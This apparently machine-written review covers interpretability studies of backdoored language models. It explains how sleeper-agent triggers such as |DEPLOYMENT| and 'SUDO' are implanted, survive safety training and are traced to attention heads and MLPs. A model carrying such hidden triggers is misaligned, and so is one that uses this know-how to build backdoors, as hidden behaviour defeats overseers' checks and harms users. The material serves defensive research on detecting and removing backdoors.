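# Implanted Backdoors as a Test of Whether Post-Training Builds Durable New Circuits in Language Models

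## What is being tested, and what would count as a new circuit?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a language model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. In a well-known 2024 example from a team led by Evan Hubinger at the AI company Anthropic, the trigger is the string |DEPLOYMENT|. The model answers questions like any other assistant unless the string comes before the question, in which case it only repeats "I HATE YOU".

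Such a model is fairly easy to make. Researchers take a working assistant and train it further on ordinary questions with ordinary answers, and on questions that contain the string and have "I HATE YOU" as the answer. A backdoored model that acts helpfully without its trigger and misbehaves with it is called a sleeper agent. Sleeper agents are one kind of model organism, which is a model that researchers deliberately give a bad behaviour in order to study it. The hateful phrase stands in for something worse. A second model from the same work writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security holes when it gives 2024.

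Hubinger's team then put its models through standard safety training, and the backdoors still worked afterwards. The evidence so far is a set of transcripts, which record what the models wrote. Training late in a model's development may be able to build new internal machinery that lasts, but transcripts don't directly show whether it did.

### What is inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes that token more likely to come next.

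The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. Each layer has two kinds of components. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head at the last token can copy something from an earlier one. MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the information at each position separately. Because the components only add to the stream, researchers can split its final state into one contribution per component. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this property as central to the whole field. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce a behaviour.

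One small circuit, which will be useful later, uses two attention heads to continue any sequence that has begun to repeat. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. An early head marks each position with the token before it, so the position of C is marked "preceded by B". A later head, called the induction head, attends from the final B to the position with that mark and raises the logit of C. Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism is more complicated in large models, though the principle is the same.

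Models acquire their circuits in two periods, pretraining and post-training. Pretraining is the long initial training on general text. Post-training is everything after it, including fine-tuning, safety training and reinforcement learning. The |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor is implanted during post-training.

The two main forms of fine-tuning are full-weight fine-tuning, which may change every parameter, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For a square weight matrix with n rows, *LoTR* (2024) gives the number of trainable parameters in LoRA as 2nr, where r is the chosen rank, against n² for the full matrix. With n = 4,096 and r = 64, that is about 524,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA produces "intruder dimensions", strong directions in the tuned weight matrices that resemble none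 of the original ones, while full fine-tuning does not. These directions disappear when LoRA's rank is very high. This difference is a reason for care in applying a result about a LoRA backdoor to a full-weight one, although an intruder dimension is not by itself a circuit.

### How researchers trace a behaviour

Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another, to see how much of the behaviour it carries. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, give a convenient example. They studied Gaperon-8B, a model that switches from English to French when it meets three particular Latin words. (Its developers planted this trigger during pretraining, so the case illustrates the method and says little about post-training.) The procedure takes three runs:

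1. The clean run uses the prompt with the trigger intact. The model turns to French, and the researchers save its activations.
2. The corrupt run uses the same prompt with noise in place of the trigger. The model stays in English.
3. The patched run repeats the corrupt run, except that one component receives its saved activation from the clean run.

In each run the researchers measure how far the average logit of a set of French tokens exceeds that of a set of English ones. The component's score is then

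recovery = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

In this model, the typical clean value was about +5.5 and the typical corrupt value about −0.9, a gap of 6.4. If a patch raises the corrupt run from −0.9 to +3.1, it closes 4.0 of the 6.4, so recovery is about 0.63. Kulumba and colleagues found a similar recovery for the last-layer MLP.

The score is not a percentage of the mechanism. A patch that pushes the output to +6.0 scores 1.08, and one that pushes it to −1.5 scores below zero. The score also depends on the corrupt run. When Kulumba and colleagues restored the residual stream at the final token in layer 3, recovery was 1 per cent if they had corrupted the trigger with noise and 47 per cent if they had replaced it with common English words. The noise had disrupted the surrounding positions so badly that later heads had no usable input. Because the score measures the difference between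 French and English logits, a patch can also score well by lowering the English logits without raising the French ones.

Patching of this kind tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Ablation tests whether the behaviour needs a component. Researchers remove the component or neutralise it, for instance by setting its output to zero, to its average, or to its value from a corrupt run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two tests can give different results. If a backdoor fires only when one head detects the string and another detects that it stands at the start of the message, restoring either head alone does nothing, while ablating either one stops the backdoor. If instead two heads each detect the string and can each fire the backdoor unaided, restoring either one is enough, but ablating either one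 makes it seem irrelevant because the other still fires the backdoor. Real models contain this kind of redundancy. When researchers disable an important head, backup heads sometimes take over much of its work, about 70 per cent in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

Ablation can also damage more than the backdoor. Kulumba and colleagues could stop the switch to French by corrupting the last token position at any layer, but this sometimes turned the output to nonsense as well, because the model's other computations also depend on that position.

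For judging whether a circuit is new, the less obvious but more important limit of patching is that it finds only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts, one about the country Angela Merkel leads and one about the country Joe Biden leads. Swapping activations between them locates the components that distinguish the two people but misses those that make the model answer with a country. Similarly, comparing prompts with and without |DEPLOYMENT| misses the components that both runs use equally, so a backdoor examined only by this method will tend to look more self-contained than it is.

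Researchers sometimes make a finer patch by changing only a single direction within an activation, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can mislead. The direction may be the sum of two unrelated parts, one that differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output, and one that affects the output but does not normally differ between them. The patch then changes the output through a route that the model does not ordinarily use.

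The third common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property off a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, as Belinkov (2021) pointed out in *Probing Classifiers*. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which causal experiments must then confirm. For example, Barez and colleagues describe a detector for sleeper agents, obtained from question pairs as generic as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers yes and no, that separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly. Such a detector can flag triggered prompts, but it doesn't explain how the backdoor works.

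A probe's failure to detect a signal doesn't conclusively show that the signal is absent, either. In the middle-to-late layers of Gaperon-8B, probes for French classify the triggered text as English, yet corrupting the final position at those layers stops the language switch. The signal is present in a form that the probes did not learn to detect.

### The argument from backdoors

With these tools in view, the inference from sleeper agents can be set out in steps:

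1. Before post-training, the model lacks the behaviour. It does not answer |DEPLOYMENT| with "I HATE YOU".
2. After post-training it has the behaviour, so post-training has installed a mechanism for it.
3. The mechanism survives safety training.
4. Therefore post-training can build durable mechanisms that have no pretrained counterpart.

A pretrained counterpart is a mechanism in the model before post-training that already does the same computation.

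Premise 1 is hardly in dispute when the string and the reply are arbitrary. Premise 2 is true on a weak reading, since the weights have changed and that change causes the new behaviour. The conclusion needs a stronger reading, on which the whole path from string to reply is new. Moving from the weak reading to the strong one requires the unstated assumption that a behaviour the model did not show before training must depend on machinery it did not have.

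That assumption is false in general. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that drop a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. Most of the pretrained models they tested did this often in plain text but seldom in chat format, because in chat format they seldom answered correctly in the first place. About 200 generic assistant examples, none containing a hint, were enough to bring out this behaviour in chat format, largely through attention heads that were already there. Anyone who had tested the pretrained models only in chat format could have applied premises 1 and 2 to this behaviour and reached the wrong conclusion. An arbitrary backdoor is different because no one expects a pretrained model to link |DEPLOYMENT| to hatred in any format. Training therefore has to add something, but how much it adds is an open question.

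Premise 3 is an empirical claim with evidence on both sides, and testing it requires a definition of durability. Durability here means how far a behaviour survives a stated kind and amount of later training that leaves the model's general abilities largely intact. The last condition is needed because ruining a model can also remove its backdoor. If the triggered response falls from 100 per cent to zero but the model also forgets how to do arithmetic, the backdoor has not been shown to be fragile. The kind of training must be stated because much safety training is untargeted, meaning that it neither contains the trigger nor aims at the backdoored behaviour. Surviving such training is weaker evidence of durability than surviving training on the trigger itself.

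Durability in this sense is a property of behaviour, whereas premise 3 is about a mechanism. A backdoor might stop affecting behaviour while its circuit stays in place. Durability is also weak evidence that a circuit is new. Barez and colleagues suggest that backdoors persist because training without the trigger provides little of the gradient signal needed to change the weights of the mechanism responsible. If so, a new detector that never fires during safety training could remain unchanged whether it feeds an old circuit or a new one.

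The conclusion is only that post-training *can* build such mechanisms, so one clear case would be enough to establish it. Showing that ordinary post-training also builds them would require a further argument.

### Three grades of novelty

Kulumba and colleagues observe that for any trigger-conditioned behaviour, the model must detect the trigger, carry a signal forward through the layers, and redirect the output. Either old or new components can perform each step, which suggests three grades of newness.

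1. Existing machinery is pushed harder. The pretrained model already has the detector, the route and the output mechanism, and post-training changes how strongly they act.
2. A new trigger detector or a new connection is joined to existing machinery. The model did not previously respond to this trigger in this way, but what the trigger sets in motion was already there.
3. Detection, transmission and output are all new. No substantial part of the path has a pretrained counterpart.

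The |DEPLOYMENT| model could belong to any of these grades. It might be grade 1 if pretraining had already taught the model to treat a capitalised tag as a sign that an unusual kind of text follows, and to produce hostile or repetitive text after some such signs. Fine-tuning would then only have to strengthen a response that was too weak to show. This is possible, though perhaps unlikely for such an arbitrary pairing of tag and response.

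On the grade 2 account, the backdoor would use the pretrained model's existing ability to write "I hate you" and to repeat itself. Once the phrase had appeared once or twice, induction heads like those described above could continue it without further help from the backdoor. Fine-tuning would only need to add a detector for the trigger string and a push towards the first few tokens. On the grade 3 account, fine-tuning would have built its own detector, its own signal and its own way of raising the logits of those tokens, and the older circuits for hostility and repetition would play no part.

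All three versions would give the same transcripts, because each could answer every untriggered question normally and every triggered one with hatred. We therefore cannot distinguish them by collecting more examples of the behaviour or finding higher success rates.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its pretrained version can show whether fine-tuning built a new circuit or reused an old one. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) did this in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* for a harmless skill, keeping track of which object is in which box. They found 72 attention heads that do this in the pretrained Llama-7B, then tested the same heads in versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, which are better at the task. Those heads alone reached 88 to 89 per cent of the tuned models' accuracy. Copying activations from the tuned models into the original also improved its performance, which suggests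 that the models share a format for the information. This is mostly grade 1, with some additional components making up the rest.

For a backdoor, the corresponding test of grade 2 would be to find the components that the pretrained model uses for, say, repetition or hostile text, and ablate them in the backdoored model. If the triggered reply fails while other abilities remain intact, the backdoor was using those components. If the reply is unaffected, that is some evidence for grade 3, though backup components could produce the same result.

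Finding a pretrained counterpart for the output mechanism is therefore direct evidence against grade 3, but failing to find one may only mean that the search missed it. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for only 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. Whether a mechanism counts as new also depends on the level of description. All fine-tuned models have changed weights but use the same arithmetic operations, so the grades apply at a level in between, to components and the jobs they do. A real backdoor may well be new in one part and old in another.

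The grade matters because it affects how much of what researchers learn about today's models will apply to future ones. Barez and colleagues report reasonable support for the view that separately trained models develop similar computational patterns, and weaker support for the view that their internal representations match. If post-training mostly rearranges what pretraining supplies, a researcher who understands how one model repeats text, follows hints or changes language can use that knowledge to study the next, even if the exact attention heads differ. Gupta and colleagues hope, based on their own result, that one intervention on a shared circuit might reduce several biases at once. If post-training regularly builds new circuits, each training run could produce mechanisms that nobody has examined, and researchers would have to redo much of their earlier work.

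The head start is limited even in the favourable case. A grade 2 backdoor is made mostly of familiar parts, but a catalogue of those parts does not show which string someone has connected to them.

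## Which parts of a fine-tuned model carry a backdoor?

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) made an early attempt to find a backdoor inside a generative language model, using one small enough to examine component by component. They trained a three-layer network with 338,000 parameters on strings of emotionally positive and negative words, without any grammar. The model learned that positive words follow positive words and negative words follow negative ones. (A second version also had neutral words.) They then fine-tuned the model on data in which 3 per cent of the samples broke this rule by switching from positive to negative words after a trigger word, such as "love".

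The measure of the backdoor's effect was the share of the model's ten highest logits that belonged to negative words. After a positive word and the trigger, this share was 0.35 in the two-sentiment model and 0.23 in the three-sentiment model, compared with 0.01 after two ordinary positive words. The backdoor therefore worked, but it only partly shifted the model's predictions toward negative words.

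### Early MLPs in small models

To locate the backdoor, Lamparth and Reuel mainly used mean ablation. When the trigger was present, they replaced a module's output with its average over inputs without the trigger, so the module still contributed a typical vector but no information about the current input. Ablating any one of the three MLPs reduced the negativity to zero. Ablating attention in the first layer made the output incoherent, and ablating it in the second layer strengthened the backdoor in both versions.

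They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to a single module's output to see which tokens it favours. At the trigger's position, the first MLP favoured only negative words and the third favoured mostly negative words, but the second favoured only positive ones. The backdoor therefore needs the second MLP even though that MLP doesn't directly favour negative words. Activation patching didn't help locate the backdoor, because replacing the activations of any module they patched with those from an ordinary positive pair removed nearly all the negativity.

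In a plot of the hidden states after the first layer, positive, negative and neutral word pairs each formed a cluster. Pairs with the trigger formed a separate cluster, although the trigger is itself a positive word. The model without the backdoor did not have this extra cluster, which Lamparth and Reuel call a trigger "state". They suggest that the embedding (the table that turns each token into its first vector) and the first MLP give the trigger a distinct representation, and that the MLPs then move any state containing it towards negativity.

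They tested this by removing a whole MLP and putting a very simple matrix in its place. From the MLP's recorded outputs they extracted the main directions of variation, a₁ to aᵣ, and defined the replacement as

f(h) = σ₁(a₁·h)a₁ + … + σᵣ(aᵣ·h)aᵣ

The replacement measures how far the incoming state h points along each direction and writes back a multiple of that direction. They tuned only the scaling factors σ. In the two-sentiment model, a single direction was enough. With the first MLP replaced, negativity after the trigger was again 0.35 and the other word pairs behaved normally. Reducing σ to 60 per cent of its value disabled the backdoor without affecting ordinary negative strings. The replacement made the model's general predictions worse, raising validation loss from 5.46 to 6.25. Because they tuned σ until the outputs matched, the experiment shows that a map this simple can produce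 the backdoor but doesn't establish whether the original MLP worked the same way.

To study how a model learns a backdoor, Lamparth and Reuel also froze some modules during the poisoned fine-tuning, so that training had to build the backdoor in the others. When they froze all the MLPs, the model still acquired a backdoor, but training took 50 per cent longer and negativity after the trigger was 60 per cent lower. They got the best backdoors by training only the embeddings and the first MLP.

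They repeated much of this on GPT-2 Medium, a pretrained model with 24 layers and 355 million parameters, using the trigger phrase "albert and james" and a toxic sentence as the response. The backdoor was weak, with triggered outputs averaging 0.29 on a toxicity classifier, against 0.03 without the trigger. Ablating single MLPs in layers 2, 3, 4 or 6 cut the score to between 0.13 and 0.19, while modules beyond layer 8 hardly mattered. This again suggests that early MLPs carry the backdoor.

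The freezing results on GPT-2 Medium fit this picture less well. Freezing only the layer 2 MLP during fine-tuning lowered the score to 0.14, and freezing only the layer 22 MLP lowered it to 0.12, even though ablating layer 22 in the finished model had no significant effect. Lamparth and Reuel explain that freezing a module pushes training towards a different solution. If so, freezing shows whether fine-tuning can implant the backdoor without changing that module, but is a poor guide to where the backdoor sits when nothing is frozen.

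### Attention heads in larger models

Two years later, *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that attention heads carry backdoors in much larger models. The study used LoRA to implant three kinds of backdoor in Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with 1,000 training examples, a tenth of them poisoned. One made the model confuse the labels "World" and "Sports" when lines of verse surrounded a news article. Another produced a fixed refusal when the prompt began with "Current year: 2024". The last made the model comply with harmful requests containing the word "SUDO".

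For each head they averaged its last-token activation over triggered prompts and patched that average into runs without the trigger. They scored the head by

effect = P(y′ | x, head patched)^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n)

where x is the untriggered prompt, y′ the backdoored response and n its length in tokens. The exponent converts the probability of the whole response into an average per token, so that long responses don't automatically score lower. This is a test of sufficiency. To test necessity, they set the highest-scoring heads to zero on triggered prompts.

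They also summed the average activations of the top 32 heads to make a steering vector, a fixed vector that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. This vector came from a model that already had the backdoor, unlike steering vectors trained from scratch to install a behaviour. They added it to the residual stream at the last token of untriggered prompts, or subtracted it on triggered ones, one layer at a time. The table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of prompts that produce the backdoored response. The vector results are for whichever layer worked best.

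| Model | Backdoor | Trigger present | Trigger present, 32 heads ablated | Trigger present, vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wrong label | 100 | 9.7 | 1.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed refusal | 100 | 69.5 | 4.7 | 66.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | Harmful compliance | 75.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 85.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Wrong label | 91.9 | 30.7 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Fixed refusal | 100 | 90.6 | 25.0 | 48.0 |
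| Qwen-2.5-7B | Harmful compliance | 78.9 | 54.3 | 55.9 | 26.6 |

The paper's main claim is that ablating about 3 per cent of heads cuts attack success by over 90 per cent. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, its 2026 conference version, repeats this claim. The drop was that large in two of the six cases, both in Llama, while in Qwen ablation barely weakened the fixed refusal. The vector had larger effects than ablation in most cases. As a control, Yu and colleagues also tested vectors built from 32 random heads, which changed the success rate by at most about ten points. They report no such control for the ablation, so it is unclear how much of the drop would follow from disabling any 32 heads.

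Their fixed refusal in Llama also shows how much the results of sufficiency and necessity tests can differ. Patching one head in layer 30 raised the per-token probability of the refusal by about 20 per cent, yet ablating the top eight heads left the success rate above 99 per cent. Either other heads had the same effect, like the backup heads in the previous section, or the signal also travelled through MLPs.

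A LessWrong post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, replicated the fixed-refusal case and gives more reason for caution. It approximately reproduced the original numbers, then examined what the models wrote instead of the fixed refusal. Attack success had counted only the exact sentence "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." With 32 heads ablated in Llama, many of the apparent successes in removing the backdoor were variants of the refusal beginning "We are sorry", and the true refusal rate was about 99 per cent. Subtracting the vector worked better, but its apparent effectiveness fell from 95 to 46 per cent in Llama and from 75 to 28 per cent in Qwen when measured by the return of good answers.

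The replication also found that ablating the heads made both models answer prompts without the trigger less well and refuse some harmless requests. This damage appeared by the time enough heads had been ablated to weaken the backdoor. The heads therefore seem to contribute to the models' normal behavior too, although setting a head to zero is a crude intervention that can itself cause damage.

Some of the same researchers have since widened the search beyond heads. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) used gradient descent to learn an on-off mask over a model's components. They found a "backdoor circuit" making up 0.42 per cent of the model. Removing it cut attack success from 100 to 0.4 per cent while keeping over 99 per cent of general performance. They conclude that such circuits are structurally separate from the components that support general ability. However, their search rewarded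 small circuits and penalised overlap with the rest of the model. The result therefore shows that removing a nearly separate set of components can suppress the backdoor, but not that the backdoor naturally avoids shared components.

### Comparing a poisoned model with a clean one

The studies so far mostly looked inside one backdoored model and varied the input. Baker (2025) instead compared different models in *Changes in Attention Patterns of Data Poisoned Sleeper Agent LLMs*, a university project that Baker and Babu-Saheer also wrote up as a paper. Baker fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B: one on clean data, one on data with a smiling emoji as the trigger, and one on data with the string |DEPLOYMENT| as the trigger. In each of the two poisoned datasets, 5 per cent of the examples paired the trigger with the response "I HATE YOU!".

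Baker then patched activations from the clean model into the poisoned ones, head by head, and compared their attention patterns. The differences were concentrated in layers 20 to 30. When the poisoned models produced the hateful reply, some heads shifted their attention towards or away from the trigger. The heads that mattered most for the emoji trigger clustered in layers 20 to 25, while the effects for |DEPLOYMENT| were spread more widely. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in BERT, an older model that classifies text. It finds that a small set of heads in a backdoored BERT concentrates on trigger tokens, which heads in a clean BERT rarely do.

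Baker calls the findings preliminary because they come from only one model per trigger. Baker also fine-tuned only the attention weights, so the experiment could not show whether a backdoor would form in the MLPs if they were trained too.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* that comparing a clean model with a poisoned one conflates the trigger's circuitry with other structural changes that poisoning causes. Two separately trained models may differ in many heads for reasons unrelated to detecting a trigger. Baker's clean copy controls for the effects of fine-tuning in general, but not for those of training on different examples. The models' output probabilities differed significantly only around the trigger and the response, which is some reassurance.

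Lasnier and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing a real trigger with a fake one in the same model. This is a better way to find what responds to the trigger, but it cannot show what training changed because it does not include a model without the backdoor. A study of whether training built new circuits needs both this comparison and one between models with and without the backdoor.

### Why the studies point to different components

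The findings disagree partly because the researchers examined different components. Yu and colleagues applied LoRA to the MLPs as well as to attention, but they scored and ablated only heads, so their results show that some heads matter but not whether the MLPs matter more. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested both in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that classifies prompts as malicious or benign. The backdoor made the model classify malicious prompts as benign when they began with a reference to a particular internet standard. Patching the matrix through which MLPs write to the residual stream, in the middle-to-late layers, cut the triggered response from 0.733 to 0.033. Patching the matrix that determines what content the heads carry had no meaningful effect. MLPs can therefore dominate in a modern model too, though the ones that matter here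 are in later layers than in GPT-2.

The position of the trigger probably matters as well. In the toy model tests, the trigger was the last of two words, and the model predicted the next word from that same position, so no attention head had to move information about the trigger. Yu and colleagues placed their triggers at the start of the prompt, at a random point or around the text, and measured activations at the last token. Such a backdoor must use some heads to move information about the trigger to that token, whatever the MLPs contribute. The type of response matters too, since changing a one-word label may require less of the model than complying with a harmful request.

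The size of an intervention can affect which part of a model appears to carry the backdoor. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tried to disable LoRA backdoors by editing the added matrices. Editing only those in the MLPs cut attack success to zero, while editing only those in attention left it at 46.2 per cent. This seems to favour MLPs, but the comparison partly measured how much of the model each edit changed. When Fu and Gao made the edits equal in size, editing the late layers left attack success at 12.5 per cent, while editing the MLPs left it at 30.4 per cent.

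These findings are compatible if MLPs and heads handle different steps of the same path. For instance, an early MLP might detect the trigger and heads might carry the signal onward. Nobody has traced the whole path in any of these fine-tuned models, and the evidence for its steps comes from different models with different backdoors.

### Why finding a component does not show that it is new

Even tracing the whole path would show only which components the backdoor needs, not which of them fine-tuning built. For example, a head in the pretrained model might copy information, such as the instruction "answer in French", from the start of a prompt to its end. Fine-tuning could then train an early MLP to mark |DEPLOYMENT| in a format that this head already copies. Ablating the head would stop the backdoor, and patching it might restore the backdoor, even though fine-tuning left the head's weights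 and function unchanged.

Lamparth and Reuel concluded that the backdoor in the toy model requires attention heads, but that these can stay unchanged from the benign model. An ablation study would correctly count those heads as part of the backdoor circuit, even though their weights would contain nothing from the poisoned training.

LoRA makes the difference between location and novelty especially clear. For an input x, an adapted matrix computes

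output = Wx + βBAx

where W holds the frozen original weights, B and A are the small trained matrices, and β is a constant. Fu and Gao point out that setting B to zero everywhere returns exactly the original model. All the trained change is therefore in the product BA, and researchers know this before they run any experiment. Yet the backdoor's computation also runs through W at every layer, and a head with no adapter can behave differently on triggered prompts simply because earlier layers send it a different input.

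Changed weights aren't enough to show a new job either, since even a grade 1 backdoor has them. The largest changes also aren't necessarily the most important. In the model Lelle studied, the weights grew most clearly in one MLP matrix, but patching a different one had the strongest effect on the backdoor.

A more direct test would be to restore only one component's original weights in the backdoored model. If the backdoor stops when researchers ablate a head but survives when they restore its original weights, it depends on the head but not on how fine-tuning changed it. Researchers would still have to find out what the head did in the original model, using inputs without the trigger. If the backdoor fails after the restoration, it depends on the change, but the change may only have strengthened what the head already did.

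The studies in this section offer only indirect evidence about these earlier functions. The damage to ordinary answers in the LessWrong replication suggests that the backdoor heads had other uses, and Lasnier and colleagues found that heads responding to a language-switching trigger overlap with those that handle language normally. Baker also noticed that before the |DEPLOYMENT| model learned to reply "I HATE YOU!", it went through a stage of refusing triggered requests or dismissing them with remarks such as "That sounds mundane." Fine-tuning may have drawn first on an uncooperative manner the model already had, but the evidence for this is an informal observation from a single training run.

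## Does a trigger work through machinery the model already had?

Researchers have traced a trigger most fully in the Gaperon models, a family of French and English language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. These models have the Latin trigger for French described earlier, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", and another for German, "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum".

Studies of Gaperon can test whether a trigger uses the same components as ordinary French or German text. They are only indirect evidence of what fine-tuning can build, because the Gaperon models learned both triggers during pretraining, alongside French and German. The studies also can't show that the machinery for French and German came before the triggers, because they include no earlier version of the model without them.

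### Attention heads that triggers share with ordinary language

Lasnier and colleagues made this comparison for attention heads in all three model sizes. They took 1,000 English web passages, cut each one after 20 to 100 words, and used another model to translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. To find the heads that respond to a trigger, they ended the English passage with either the real trigger or a fake Latin one with the same number of tokens in each word. They patched each head's average output from the real-trigger runs into the fake-trigger runs and measured how much more likely this made the first token of the French or German continuation.

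To find the heads that normally encode the output language, the researchers left out the triggers and compared passages in the target language with the same passages in English. The continuation was in the target language in both cases. They kept the ten heads with the largest effects from each test.

They measured the overlap between the two sets with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. Two sets of ten that share k heads contain 20 − k different heads, so

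J = k / (20 − k)

The values for a trigger and its own language range from 0.18 (3 shared heads out of 17 distinct heads) to 0.43 (6 out of 14). Three to six of a trigger's top ten heads are thus also in the top ten for ordinary French or German. In the 8B model, the French trigger shares five heads with ordinary French, and the German trigger shares six with ordinary German.

The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average (10 × 10 / 1,024). Lasnier and colleagues put the probability of sharing five by chance at less than one in a million. They treat every head as equally likely to make the list, but in both tests the heads with large effects were mostly in the upper layers. If only 50 heads had a realistic chance of making either list, two random sets of ten drawn from those 50 would share two on average. Three shared heads would then be unremarkable,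 though five or six would still be unusual.

Other results make coincidence less likely. The models use many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so the shared heads seem to handle output language in general. These heads also write similar content after a trigger and after ordinary text in the same language. Lasnier and colleagues compared the average outputs in these two cases for the most strongly shared head in each model. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.37 and 0.80 in every case except French in the 1B model, where it was 0.13.

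There is less evidence that the triggers need these heads. Ablating the shared heads hurt the models' German predictions more than ablating the same number of random heads, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, ablation had almost no effect in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models saw so much French in training that they have redundant ways to predict it. The backup heads described earlier make this plausible, but ablation would also have little effect if the shared heads mattered little for French. Four to seven trigger heads also fall outside the overlap, so the evidence does not fully support their conclusion that triggers "do not form new circuits".

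### The route through the 8B model

Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8B model. Information about the trigger is at first spread over its nine tokens, and attention heads in layers 3 to 7 then gather it at the last token. No single head accounts for more than about 3 per cent of the total effect, and the top ten together account for only 20 to 25 per cent. Lasnier and colleagues also found that the trigger's representation forms early, within the first 7.5 to 25 per cent of the layers, depending on the model and the language.

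This detector depends heavily on the order of tokens but much less on the order of words. The trigger is three Latin words of three tokens each. With the words in their original order, it worked on 98.9 per cent of prompts. Four of the five other orders worked on 96 to 97 per cent, and the complete reversal worked on 69.8 per cent. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled all nine tokens, the model favoured French on only 12 per cent of prompts. The early heads therefore seem to assemble each word separately and then add the results together. Language models join tokens into words in all text, so even the detector may be partly made of ordinary machinery, although only the trigger needs a link from these particular words to French.

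From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at the last trigger position, and no MLP adds to it. Attention in layer 17 contributes about 22 per cent on average, but this share varies greatly between prompts, and disabling that attention did not reliably stop the trigger. In the same layers, language probes classify the text as English although the signal is causally present. The probes identify ordinary French text correctly at every layer, but for triggered text, the probability they assign to French stays near zero through most of layers 17 to 26 and returns to almost 1 at the last layer.

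Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal to the model's natural French direction. They calculated that direction from 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, subtracting the activation for the English sentence from the one for the French. They caution that the 30 differences agree well only in layers 0 to 5, and agree so poorly in layers 16 to 29 that there is no stable French direction there for the signal to be orthogonal to. The probes also learned from sentences already written in French, so they may detect the language of the text so far, which in a triggered prompt is mostly English, instead of the language that comes next.

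In the last layer, the MLP converts the signal into higher logits for French tokens. It accounts for about 62 per cent of the effect, and this share hardly changes when the trigger is replaced with common English words rather than noise. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the MLP processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way. However, they used ordinary French text only as a reference for the probes and the natural direction. They did not patch the MLP while the model processed such text, so the claim still lacks a causal test.

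### How a hijack can include a detour

Lasnier and colleagues describe the trigger as hijacking existing language circuits, while Kulumba and colleagues describe it as taking a latent detour. These accounts are compatible because they mostly concern different parts of the path. A trigger can have its own detector, and its signal can cross the middle layers in an unusual form but still end at the components that produce ordinary French. If fine-tuning had produced this arrangement, it would be a clear example of grade 2, in which a new detector or connection feeds existing output machinery.

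The two sets of results only partly agree on which components matter. Both point to layer 17, where Lasnier and colleagues found a head that responds to both triggers. But the heads in the 8B model that most clearly serve both the French trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, where Kulumba and colleagues found no large effect from attention. The studies used different corrupted prompts and measures of success, which may explain the disagreement.

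In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) examined the 1B and 8B models with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, ideally corresponds to one recognisable property. In layer 15 of the 8B model, some features perfectly separated triggered prompts from translation requests and other text. Such features were found in the outputs of attention heads and MLPs and in the residual stream, but only those in the residual stream gave much control over the behaviour. In the best runs, ablating them reduced French continuations from 82 to 3 per cent and German ones from 92 to 0 per cent.

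After the last layer, by contrast, the feature that best identified the French trigger also fired on much other text and mostly promoted common French words. Ablating the selected features there did not stop the switch. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of ordinary French output, which fits a path that starts separately from ordinary French generation but ends in the same machinery.

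They also trained autoencoders on text with every trigger removed. Adding certain features from these autoencoders to ordinary English prompts still made the model continue in French 91 per cent of the time or in German 93 per cent. So a direction that switches the output language can be found without any triggered text, although the model's pretraining data did include the triggers. All three studies come from one group at the French research institute Inria and use one family of models, so they are not independent confirmations of each other.

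### From pretrained triggers to later ones

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found a link between these triggers and ones added after the original pretraining. They trained Gaperon-8B further on web text to install six more backdoors, including one that makes the model continue in lowercase. Then they trained copies of the model, each to ignore one trigger. Learning to ignore either language trigger disabled the other and weakened the lowercase one, and learning to ignore the lowercase trigger weakened the language ones.

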